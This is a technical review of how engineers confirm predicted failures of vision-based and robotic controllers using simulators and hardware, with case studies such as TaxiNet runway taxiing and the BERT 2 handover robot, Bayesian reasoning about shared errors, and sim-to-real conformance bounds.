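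*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the backward calculation to three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. It used a neural network to approximate V because a grid becomes too large as variables are added. The side marking misled TaxiNet again, but the aircraft's evening shadow had no significant effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result on shadows. The later study's version of TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before it processes the image, which may weaken a shadow's effect. The specifications also differ. A shadow that pulls the aircraft 3 m off course violates Boeing's 1.5 m limit but doesn't take it off the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline.

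Fremont and colleagues then used their scenarios to generate new training images. Each new network trained on as many images as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New sample spread evenly over conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New sample with more images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

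Training on more varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the intersection remained difficult. Even the network trained with extra intersection images usually strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team continued training the network from the table's second row with additional intersection images, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Engineers therefore need to repeat the other tests after retraining a network to fix a reproduced failure.

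### Generated images

Katz and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every state and every plausible image, which neither sampling nor falsification can give. They replaced the camera with the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of runway. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two free numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Its output is the controller's input, so the team could join the generator and controller into one network with only four inputs.

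For each of the 16,384 cells, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles over all the states in the cell and all the images the generator could produce for them. The team then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps leads off the runway. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. From a heading within 10° of the centreline, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

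The remaining cells are inconclusive because a violation there may be spurious. Most of these cells are near the edge and point outwards, where even perfect perception would probably not help. The team did not replay any of them, but it did simulate nine other starts with X-Plane images and with generated images. The aircraft followed similar, safe paths with both.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Chakraborty and Bansal studied the same runway, and the marking misled their network in a run that started at 110 m. Katz and colleagues' images begin about 300 m along. If both teams measured from the same point, the generator's training images did not include the marking, and nothing in them would have led it to reproduce the marking. The proof and the failure would then be compatible, because they concern different parts of the runway.

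### Learned simulators

A world model is a network that learns to generate what a machine would observe. Some world models also predict how the scene changes after each action, so they can replace a whole simulator. The GAN above is a simpler, related network that only generates images. Researchers have since built models that are easier to analyse, as well as much larger ones that generate video of driving and other tasks.

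The free numbers in a GAN have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell from a counterexample with the values 0.3 and −0.7 what light or weather to set in a simulator. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a model in which each free number stands for a physical quantity such as the lighting. An engineer can copy a counterexample's values into an ordinary simulator and check whether the failure occurs there too.

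The model is small enough to train in under a minute on one graphics processor. In the taxiing problem and an emergency-braking problem, it reproduced unseen images more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. The team also improved the verification procedure. For a braking system with a GAN as its camera, an earlier tool left 38% of the states undecided, while the new procedure decided all of them. It decided over 80% of the states for a version with colour images and a world model. When the procedure finds a failure, it recalculates the run at higher precision, which guards against rounding errors but not errors in the generated images.

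#### Invented and hidden failures

A learned simulator can cause a false failure by producing an image that no camera would record. Katz and colleagues noticed visual artefacts when the GAN's free numbers were close to their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted the numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. Such artefacts could make a good controller steer wrongly. A sequence of images can also be impossible even if each image is realistic. Akinwande and colleagues' formal model lets the lighting change independently at every step, so the scene can flicker between bright and dark. Any failure that depends on this flicker would not occur in steady light.

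Hidden failures are harder to notice because there is no predicted failure to replay. Katz and colleagues rejected one GAN they had trained because it produced only views between the centreline dashes, a common fault known as mode collapse. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a model that generates exactly one image for each physical state. This simplifies the analysis, but the model cannot show the same state in both sun and shade, so it cannot reveal a controller that fails in only one of them. Training can also remove small details. A model trained to minimise the average error per pixel can leave out a faint marking because doing so barely increases the error, even if that marking would mislead the controller.

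Video models that build each frame partly from earlier ones can also accumulate mistakes. If an obstacle fades over several frames, the machine drives through the place where it stood and the simulator records no collision. The machine may also crash into an obstacle that the model has added by mistake.

#### Agreement with reality

These studies mostly measured agreement between a learned model and a conventional simulator. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each X-Plane training image. In the worst case for their chosen generator, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Akinwande and colleagues also trained their world model on simulated camera images. Neither comparison can detect the conventional simulator's own errors, such as paint that reflects too little light. None of the TaxiNet studies tested a predicted failure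 on a real aircraft.

A controller can take opposite actions on two images that differ in only a few pixels, while a large difference in the sky may have no effect. Image similarity is therefore less useful for reproducing failures than comparing the controller's actions on both sets of images and then checking whether the same runs fail.

Akinwande and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues (2026) as showing that failures found in world models can transfer to real systems, but don't say how often. To estimate a rate, a team would have to test both predicted failures and predicted successes on hardware, since testing only the predicted failures would never uncover real failures that the learned simulator shows as successes.

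A simpler check is to take a real photograph from the predicted position in the predicted light and run the controller's network on it. If the network makes the same mistake, the perception error is not an artifact of the learned simulator. Whether the error causes a crash still depends on the later images and how the machine moves.

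## What a reproduction adds to the evidence

When a simulator reproduces a failure predicted from a formal model, engineers become more confident that the physical machine would fail in the same situation. Their argument has four steps:

1. The formal model predicts that the machine fails in a particular situation.
2. The simulator shows the same failure in that situation, with the same cause.
3. The formal model and the simulator could each be wrong, but for different reasons.
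4. It would be a coincidence if both were wrong in the same way, so the failure is probably real.

Engineers can check the prediction and the cause of the simulated failure with the methods described earlier, such as replaying the network's output and reading the trace. It is much harder to check that the prediction and the simulation would be wrong for different reasons, and most of the argument's strength depends on this independence.

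### An example with numbers

Suppose a formal tool predicts 100 failures, of which 30 would occur on the physical machine. Suppose also that the simulator reproduces 80% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70, which gives 24 real failures and 14 false ones. A reproduced failure is therefore real in 24 of 38 cases, or 63%. Of the 62 failures that the simulator does not reproduce, 6 are real, or about 10%.

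Now suppose the simulator has many of the same mistaken assumptions as the formal model, so that it reproduces 70% of the false failures.

| | Mostly different errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures reproduced | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| False failures reproduced | 14 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Chance that a reproduced failure is real | 63% | 33% |
| Chance that a failure not reproduced is real | 10% | 22% |

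With shared errors, a reproduction raises the probability only from 30% to 33%. Yet the team would have reproduced 73 of its 100 predictions instead of 38, which could easily look like a better result.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to use with odds:

odds after reproduction = odds before × (share of real failures reproduced ÷ share of false failures reproduced)

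The odds start at 30 to 70. With mostly different errors, the ratio is 80/20 = 4, which gives odds of 120 to 70, or a probability of about 63%. With shared errors, the ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. A second simulator with the same ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 63% to 87% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but would leave it at 63% if its errors were exactly the same.

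These figures are invented, and a real project would struggle to measure its own. To find out how often a simulator reproduces false failures, a team needs predictions it has already shown to be false on hardware.

### Shared errors

A simulated failure can depend heavily on the choice of simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran lane-keeping networks in three driving simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in Donkey or BeamNG. When the team searched in one simulator at a time, on average only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators. The figure rose to 70% when the search ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which the results agreed. The team assume that a failure in all three simulators reveals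 a true defect of the driving system. But all three give the network rendered images, so a failure caused by rendering could occur in all of them but not on a real road.

A formal model and a simulator can share errors in their equations, such as the wrong braking force mentioned earlier, and also in their sensor models and specification. If both overestimate the distance sensor's delay, both show the car braking too late. If someone typed a required gap of 5 m instead of 0.5 m into the shared specification, both report violations that are not real failures.

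A reproduction provides no evidence about assumptions that the simulator and the formal model share, but it can test their other assumptions. If the simulator has detailed tyres and the formal model has none, a reproduction suggests that leaving out the tyres did not cause the predicted failure, even if both use the same specification. Webster and colleagues warn against model-checking and simulating a single formal model because both analyses then contain the same modelling and coding errors. They cite an earlier team that avoided this problem by building a simulator and a formal model of a robot's software separately.

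*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes the same problem for software that translates programs by two different routes. If the results disagree, at least one route is wrong, but if they agree, either both routes are right or both have errors that lead to the same wrong result. Such matching errors have occurred in the project itself, through a component that both routes used.

Separate teams can also make the same errors. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tested 48 programs and found 429 cases in which at least two failed together, compared with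 about 115 expected if the errors were independent. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the shared specification. Programs written by different agents and in different languages also failed together, so having one AI agent write the formal model and another write the simulator would not make the two independent.

Redundancy still helped in that experiment. A single program failed in 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed in 131. Shared errors therefore make agreement less valuable, but not necessarily worthless.

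Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much confidence a second line of evidence adds. Their example combines a formal proof that a system meets its specification with tests that the system passed. An incorrect specification would undermine the proof, and an incorrect oracle, which decides whether each test passed, would undermine the tests. These doubts are linked because the same misunderstanding of the requirement may have caused both errors. Two arguments that each justify 90% confidence therefore do not automatically justify 99% together. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds. For some combinations of beliefs, however, a second argument that fully supported the claim reduced overall confidence. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether this happens with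 real experts and systems.

### What non-reproduction can mean

If the predicted failure does not appear in the simulator, the prediction may be spurious. There are at least three other explanations, and under any of them the failure may still be real.

The simulator may lack the behaviour that triggers the failure, as when the default traffic in the highway study almost never braked hard. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) explain in *SimFusion* that simple driving simulators typically give the controller exact positions instead of sensor data, and calculate the car's path from its speed and steering angle without modelling the forces on it. A failure that depends on a lidar misreading or a skid cannot occur in such a simulator. The team consider it worse for a simple simulator to miss a failure that a detailed one shows than to report an extra one, which only wastes effort. They trained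 a program to predict when two simulators would disagree and ran only those cases in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, this found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as running every test there. The study didn't check those failures on a real car.

The engineer may also have set up the run incorrectly, so that the predicted situation never arose. Suppose this happens in half of all attempts in the example above. The simulator then reproduces only 40% of the real failures and 10% of the false ones, and the chance that a failure it does not reproduce is real rises from 10% to 22%. A monitor like RoadLogic's removes this problem by identifying the runs in which the situation never arose, so that the engineer can discard them.

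Finally, the failure may be random and happen not to occur in a particular run. The randomness can come from the simulator, as described earlier, or from the controller. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested a vision-language-action model that turns random noise into robot movements, so the same instruction and starting position can lead to different movements. They cite an earlier study in which up to 74% of the tests in some driving set-ups were flaky, meaning that identical runs gave different results.

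It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of ten. Valle and colleagues also shortened failing tests by removing parts and rerunning the rest several times to check that the same failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added unrelated randomness. This is a reason to start the simulation of a predicted failure shortly before the critical moment where possible.

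### When a physical test is still worthwhile

A physical test is most useful when the remaining doubt is about something the formal model and the simulator share. If both take the braking force from the same data sheet, the team can check that value by braking the real car on an empty track, which is much safer and cheaper than staging the predicted crash.

A severe failure may justify a physical test even if the simulator did not reproduce it. If the failure has a 10% chance of being real and a physical test would settle whether it is, the test is worth running when missing the failure would cost more than ten times as much as the test. At a 22% chance, the threshold falls to about four and a half times. A reproduced failure may not need a physical test if the remedy is cheap and harmless, because the team can just make the change.

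### The BERT 2 handover study

Webster and colleagues compared all three levels and documented how they resolved the differences. Their robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. In the task they studied, it picks up an object and holds it out. The person looks at the object, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, pull and hand position. A motion-tracking system measures gaze and hand position, and small changes in the robot's finger positions indicate the pull.

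The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory (requirement 1a), or at least 60% in a research laboratory (1b). The team began with a formal model of about 300 lines for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. In the model, the person always did the right thing and each sensor reading was correct 95% of the time, which was a rough guess. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. The rate was so high because the modelled robot kept taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading usually only delayed the handover.

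The simulation ran the robot's real control code in ROS, a framework that connects a robot's programs, and used Gazebo to simulate the physics. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which was impossible in the formal model. The automatic check for requirement 1 would also have missed these drops, because it started only after the sensors had confirmed that the person was ready. The team rewrote the check to start when the robot grasped the object. 80 of 100 simulated handovers then succeeded.

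To find out which level was wrong about dropped objects, the team had the physical robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, so the formal model's rate of zero was too low and the simulator's rate of 20% was far too high. Ten volunteers then practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, and each did ten trials. Of these 100 trials, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the object in two, failed to detect the pull in seven and misjudged the hand's position in three.

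The team corrected the simulator first:

- They replaced default values for weights, materials and joint limits with more realistic ones, which reduced the number of dropped objects.
- They made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings, the rate at which the real system had made this error.
- They lowered the minimum pull of the simulated person from 5 newtons to 1 newton, by trial and error, until the robot missed the pull about as often as in the physical trials.

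In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of the handovers succeeded. In one run, the control code crashed because a motion-planning program did not respond in time, which had never happened in the physical trials. If the true rate of such crashes is one in 500, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 physical trials is only 18%.

Next, the team replaced the formal model's guessed sensor error rates with the measured ones, but the calculated success rate stayed at almost 100%. The model was applying error rates measured per handover to each of the many sensor readings within a handover. The team therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, then added dropped objects and the planning crash.

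| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor errors | 100.0% |
| Simulator before tuning | 80% |
| Physical trials | 88% |
| Simulator after tuning | 87.8% |
| Formal model with measured sensor errors | 100.0% |
| ... and one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| ... and dropped objects | 88.2% |
| ... and the planning crash | 88.0% |

The team also checked seven other requirements but did not try to bring those results into agreement. The table shows the number of violations and the number of runs that could test each requirement, for both simulation and physical trials.

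| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. No handover if the person is not ready | always met | 0 of 53 | not tested |
| 3. Handover if the person is ready | met with 88.0% probability | 0 of 446 | 10 of 98 |
| 4. Decision within a time limit | always met | 1 of 500 | 0 of 93 |
| 5. Robot releases the object, refuses or times out | met with 99.8% probability | 1 of 500 | 0 of 93 |
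| 6. Hand stays open if the person is too close | not modelled | 0 of 500 | 0 of 25 |
| 7. Restricted speed at the start | not modelled | 63 of 500 | 20 of 98 |
| 8. Hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | not tested | 0 of 90 |

The difference on requirement 3 came from its translation into code. The simulation check treated the person as ready only if the sensors had confirmed it, so it could not detect a sensor that missed a person who was ready. Requirement 8 went untested in simulation because the simulated person and robot never came within 10 cm of each other, although real people came that close to the physical robot. The volunteers were always ready, so no physical trial could test requirement 2. BERT 2 sometimes started too fast both in simulation and in physical trials, and the team recommended a speed limit for when it resets.

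This study is only indirect evidence about reproducing predicted failures, because the first formal model predicted almost no failures. The simulator revealed the dropped objects, and the physical tests showed how much it exaggerated them.

### Five robots in a cloakroom

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to a group of robots, using two simulators. Five round robots, each 25 cm across, moved at random around a square room 3.7 m wide, looking for three carriers to bring to a deposit area. The robots were supposed to stay out of a red zone of 85 × 185 cm in front of a fire exit and to enter the amber zone around it only one at a time.

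The low-fidelity simulator assumed perfect object detection and removed each carrier once a robot had delivered it. The team ran it 1,000 times for 200 simulated seconds each. The high-fidelity simulator, again Gazebo, modelled friction and collisions and ran the same code as the physical robots, but the team ran it only ten times. They then used data from both simulators to build formal models for PRISM. For the low-fidelity model, PRISM returned a counterexample with a robot in the red zone at time step 11. Finally, they ran five physical trials and tracked the robots with external cameras.

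All levels showed violations of the fire-exit rule, but the average times in the zones differed considerably.

| Situation | High-fidelity simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The team attribute such differences to the random movement and to small simulation errors that build up during a run. The cameras also lost sight of robots under carriers, once for almost 23 seconds, which may have raised or lowered the physical figures.

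The agreement on the violation itself is weak evidence that the models are accurate, because almost any model of this room would have predicted it. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor, and the robots had no instruction to avoid it. If each of five robots were equally likely to be anywhere on the floor, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or 91 of the 200 seconds.

The formal result is not independent of the simulations either. The formal model built from the high-fidelity data has 46 states with a robot in the red zone, one for each second of the average time spent there in simulation. PRISM could find a violation only because the simulated robots had already broken the rule. The physical trials are separate evidence and confirm that the robots break the rule in practice.

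The comparison led to one correction. The low-fidelity simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and its designers added one after the verification engineers pointed this out.

### Agreement produced by tuning

The final success rates in the handover study lie within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the team had adjusted the formal model and the simulator with this aim. A sceptic can object that they manufactured the agreement. The arithmetic of the formal model supports this objection. Its success rate is the probability that the planner responds, the robot keeps hold of the object, and the sensors detect the pull and the hand:

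0.998 × 0.980 × 0.929 × 0.969 = 0.880

All the factors except the first come from the same 100 trials that gave the 88% physical success rate. The result was therefore bound to be close to 88%, so it is not an independent estimate.

The physical trials are also less precise than the agreement suggests. If the trials are independent, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 93%. The physical trials alone are therefore enough to show that the robot meets the 60% requirement and misses the 95% one.

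Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues designed a group of mobile robots and wrote a formal model and simulation code for it. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025), they report that repeated simulations confirmed the model checker's predictions, including rare safety problems. But they had developed the model and the code together. They copied changes in the code back into the model and adjusted the model's level of detail until it behaved like the code in selected scenarios. To keep the two consistent, they also wrote their own route planner instead of using a standard one. The agreement is good evidence that the model describes the code, which was their aim, but much weaker evidence about physical robots, which could differ from both.

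Tuning is still legitimate, since a model with a known error needs correcting. To show that the corrected model holds beyond the data used to tune it, a team can reserve some trials for the final comparison. Webster and colleagues do not report such trials, but their published results allow a rough version of this test. The first five volunteers completed 43 of 50 handovers and the other five completed 45. A model tuned to the first group would have predicted 86% for the second, which achieved 90%, a difference well within the range of chance.

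Trials under changed conditions would be a harder test. The formal model already includes a probability that the person loses interest, but the team set it to zero. They could raise it, record the new prediction and then ask volunteers to look away during some handovers. This would also provide the missing physical test of requirement 2.

Recording the reason for each change helps because some reasons are much stronger than others. The team limited each sensor to one reading because of how they measured the error rates, and that reason would hold even if the change had made the agreement worse. They had no measurements of how hard the volunteers pulled, so they chose the 1-newton minimum only because it gave roughly the right number of failures. Another error in the simulated pressure sensor could have produced the same number, in which case the simulator would be unreliable for people who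 pull differently.

A team can also leave a disagreement unresolved. Webster and colleagues give the example of three levels that give reliability estimates of 92%, 93% and 98% for a system. All three support the claim that the system's reliability is at least 92%, which may be enough to meet the requirement.

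## Measuring how closely simulation matches hardware

If engineers know a simulator's maximum error, they can tell which simulated failures are too severe for that error to explain. Suppose a simulated car comes 0.8 m closer to a pedestrian than the specification allows, and the simulated distance is never off by more than 0.5 m. The real car would then come at least 0.3 m too close.

A bound like this 0.5 m describes conformance, meaning how far one system's behaviour can depart from another's. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) defines conformance by the largest distance between the two systems' traces when both receive the same input, taken over all permitted inputs. Proving such a bound takes complete equations for both systems, which nobody has for a real car, so engineers usually search for inputs that make the traces diverge.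 The true bound may be larger than any distance they find, because they may have missed a worse input.

### Distances between two runs

The simplest measure is the pointwise distance, the largest difference between the traces at any one moment:

d = max<sub>t</sub> |x<sub>real</sub>(t) − x<sub>sim</sub>(t)|

Small delays can make the pointwise distance between a simulated run and a real one misleadingly large. Suppose the simulated gap between two cars shrinks from 20 m to 5 m at 5 m/s, and the real gap does the same 0.4 s later. The pointwise distance reaches 2 m, although the smallest gap is 5 m in both runs.

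Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axis to match the traces as well as possible, then averages the remaining differences. This removes the effect of a delay between the traces, but the averaging hides brief discrepancies. Fremont and colleagues point out that two paths that differ by 1 m at a single point out of many have an average distance of about zero. A car can hit somebody in that moment, so a small average doesn't guarantee that a run is safe.

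The Skorokhod metric also allows shifts in time, but it counts them as part of the distance and keeps the worst deviation instead of the average. A retiming r is a stretching and compressing of the time axis that keeps events in order. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest value that any retiming can give for

max( max<sub>t</sub> |r(t) − t| , max<sub>t</sub> |x<sub>sim</sub>(r(t)) − x<sub>real</sub>(t)| )

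The first part is in seconds and the second in metres, so the engineer has to decide how many metres count as much as one second. The table counts one metre as much as one second.

| Difference between the runs | Pointwise | Time warping | Skorokhod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes 0.4 s late at 5 m/s | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 m apart at one moment of a steady drive | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| 1 m apart throughout a steady drive | 1 | 1 | 1 |

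In the first row, the best retiming shifts the trace by a third of a second and leaves a mismatch of a third of a metre.

Reachable-set conformance requires every behaviour of the real machine to lie within the set of behaviours that the model allows, rather than comparing individual runs. If the model allows a car to brake at anything from 4 to 6 m/s², a real car that brakes at 4.7 m/s² conforms. As with the abstractions described earlier, a safety proof for the model then applies to the real car. A counterexample may not, because the model may crash only when it brakes at 4 m/s², which the real car never does.

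Random systems need another definition, since even two runs of the same machine differ. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compares two models only on the specifications of interest. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Qin, Hashemi and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a specification about equally often and still behave completely differently. Comparing the distributions of outcomes has a similar weakness. If the gap at some moment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 m in both systems, the distributions are identical, but paired runs can still differ by 3.3 m on average. Qin and colleagues therefore measure the distance between paired runs and how often it stays below a limit. This suits reproducing a counterexample, which concerns a particular run.

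### When a simulated failure is also a real one

The robustness value ρ of a run cannot change by more than the pointwise distance, provided that both are in the same units. For the requirement that a gap always stays above a limit, the reason is simple. If the real and simulated gaps never differ by more than ε, their smallest values can't differ by more than ε either. The result also holds for combined requirements, because the rules for calculating ρ only take the smaller or larger of such margins or reverse their sign. So

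ρ<sub>sim</sub> − ε ≤ ρ<sub>real</sub> ≤ ρ<sub>sim</sub> + ε

A simulated run with ρ below −ε therefore also fails on hardware, and one with ρ above ε is also safe on hardware. If ρ is between −ε and ε, the simulation doesn't determine whether the hardware fails.

| ρ in simulation | ε | Possible ρ on hardware | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 m | 0.5 m | −1.3 to −0.3 m | real failure |
| −0.8 m | 1 m | −1.8 to +0.2 m | undecided |
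| +0.8 m | 0.5 m | +0.3 to +1.3 m | really safe |

In the undecided case, the team can measure the simulator's error more precisely or look for a more severe failure nearby, for example by starting deeper inside the counterexample region.

The bound ε must apply to the quantity that the specification limits. If the simulator can misplace each of two cars by 0.5 m, the simulated gap between them can be off by 1 m. Errors also add up along the workflow. If the formal model and the simulator differ by at most 0.3 m, and the simulator and the car by at most 0.5 m, a counterexample guarantees a real failure only if its ρ in the formal model is below −0.8 m. Many counterexamples from solvers violate the specification by less than that. Current driving simulators may be too inaccurate to guarantee a real failure even from severe counterexamples. Fremont and colleagues measured Skorokhod distances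 of about 5 to 11 between track tests and simulations.

### The effect of shifts in time

Deshmukh and colleagues proved a similar transfer result for the Skorokhod metric. If one trace satisfies a specification and another is less than δ away, the second satisfies a relaxed version of that specification. The relaxed version loosens limits on values according to how much a change of δ can affect them, and it widens time windows. Because an event and the response to it can each shift by up to δ, a response due between a and b seconds after the event becomes due between a − 2δ and b + 2δ seconds after it.

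Suppose the gap between two cars must return to 15 m within 30 seconds of an emergency stop, and δ is 0.5. If the simulated car meets this requirement, the real gap is guaranteed only to reach 14.5 m within 31 seconds. A simulated failure carries over to the real car only if the simulated car misses even this relaxed requirement. If the simulated gap takes 30.6 seconds to return to 15 m, the simulated car has failed, but the real car might still meet the original requirement.

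Timing errors matter less for requirements without a time window. Retiming a run doesn't change its smallest gap, so for "the gap always exceeds 2.5 m" only the error in the gap matters. This is useful for collisions, but many requirements on comfort or response time have time windows. In one of Deshmukh and colleagues' case studies, two models that differed only in their numerical integration method drifted far enough apart to break a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

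Recorded traces consist of samples, which the software joins with straight lines. These lines can miss the true path, so Deshmukh and colleagues add the largest possible error to the measured distance twice, once for each trace. If the lines can miss by up to 0.05 m, they add 0.1 m.

### Estimating the gap from paired runs

Nobody can try every input on a physical machine, so in practice ε comes from a sample and holds only with a stated probability. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured it for small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next state with the prediction of a very simple model. They repeated this and took the largest error as their bound. After N independent samples,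 the confidence that at most a share p of future errors will exceed the bound is at least

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With 600 samples and p = 0.5%, the confidence level is 95%. The team collected 2,400 samples in total, and fewer than 0.5% of the errors exceeded the bound.

They then added random disturbances up to this size to the model and looked for controllers that still avoided obstacles in simulation. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on a four-legged robot. On their own, these results are compatible with failure rates of up to about 7% and 26% respectively, so most of the claimed confidence comes from the measured bound.

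That bound covers a single time step of 0.033 seconds. If it held in exactly 99.5% of steps and the steps were independent, it would hold throughout only 37% of 200-step runs. A single error above the bound would not necessarily cause a crash, but a per-step guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole run.

Measuring whole runs avoids this problem. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares ρ in simulation with ρ on a walking robot. The method searches for the test conditions with the largest expected difference, then subtracts this difference from the lowest simulated ρ to get a lower bound for the real robot. The bound applies to the average ρ under each condition, so an individual run can still fall below it. The search also assumes that the difference changes fairly smoothly from one condition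 to the next, which may not be true where a small change decides whether the robot falls.

Conformal prediction needs no such smoothness. Qin and colleagues use it to bound the distance between the two runs in the next pair, based on the pairs already collected. They sort the k measured distances from smallest to largest and, for 95% probability, take the one at position 0.95 × (k + 1), rounded up. For 50 pairs this is the 49th. The method needs at least 19 pairs, because with fewer the position lies beyond the end of the list and there is no finite bound. In an example with a simple car model, 50 pairs gave a bound of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71, so a small sample was enough for a useful estimate.

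If at least 95% of simulated runs have a ρ above some value c, and 95% of pairs of simulated and real runs differ in ρ by at most ε, then at least 90% of real runs have a ρ above c − ε, because the two 5% exceptions add up to at most 10%.

#### Bounds from ordinary operation

The sampling methods of Akella and Qin assume that the next situation comes from the same distribution as the measured ones. A counterexample usually doesn't come from that distribution, because a solver searches for violations regardless of how common they are. A team might compare the simulator with a real car during 500 ordinary drives and find a maximum error of 0.2 m. If the car rarely braked harder than 2 m/s² on those drives, the measurements would be weak evidence of the simulator's error in an emergency stop in which the tyres slide. A machine that works well spends little time close to a failure, where the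 physics is often hardest to simulate.

Akella and colleagues found that the gap between simulation and hardware for their walking robot also depended on the environment, so a value measured on a laboratory floor may not apply outdoors.

One remedy is to let the bound vary with the situation. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator. They sample closely spaced states across the whole permitted range, run the simulator repeatedly from each with every possible command, and compare the average next state with the model's prediction. They then fit a function that stays above all the differences, with extra allowances for random variation and for states between the samples.

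The new gap function was designed to account for randomness after tests of a Turtlebot controller that relied on an earlier function, which ignored it. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same start. Even the new function bounds only the average next state, and the method needs far more runs than most teams could do on hardware.

A cheaper option is to run the same tests on hardware and in simulation under conditions close to the predicted failure. For a braking failure, the team can drive the real car on an empty track behind a simulated lead car, then compare the real car's stopping distance with the one in simulation.

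### Estimating a failure rate from simulations and a few real trials

Sometimes a team needs to know how often a machine fails rather than whether one particular failure is real. Simulation alone can give a precise failure rate that may not hold for the hardware. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, sample simulated scenarios until they can state, with a chosen confidence, that violations are rarer than a chosen limit. They note that such methods' conclusions depend on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones. They also tested their controllers on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor.

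Prediction-powered inference uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulations. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation and run additional simulations without real counterparts. Their estimate is the average result of the additional simulations plus the average real-minus-simulated difference across the pairs. For example, suppose a robot fails in 12% of 1,000 additional simulations, and in 50 paired trials it fails 8 times in reality and 5 times in simulation. The correction is 16% − 10% = 6 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 18%.

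The team tested this on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, scoring each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. For a policy trained on a single task, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both in simulation and on the real robot, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Adding the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. For a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. In another experiment, the correlation was close to zero and simulation did not help.

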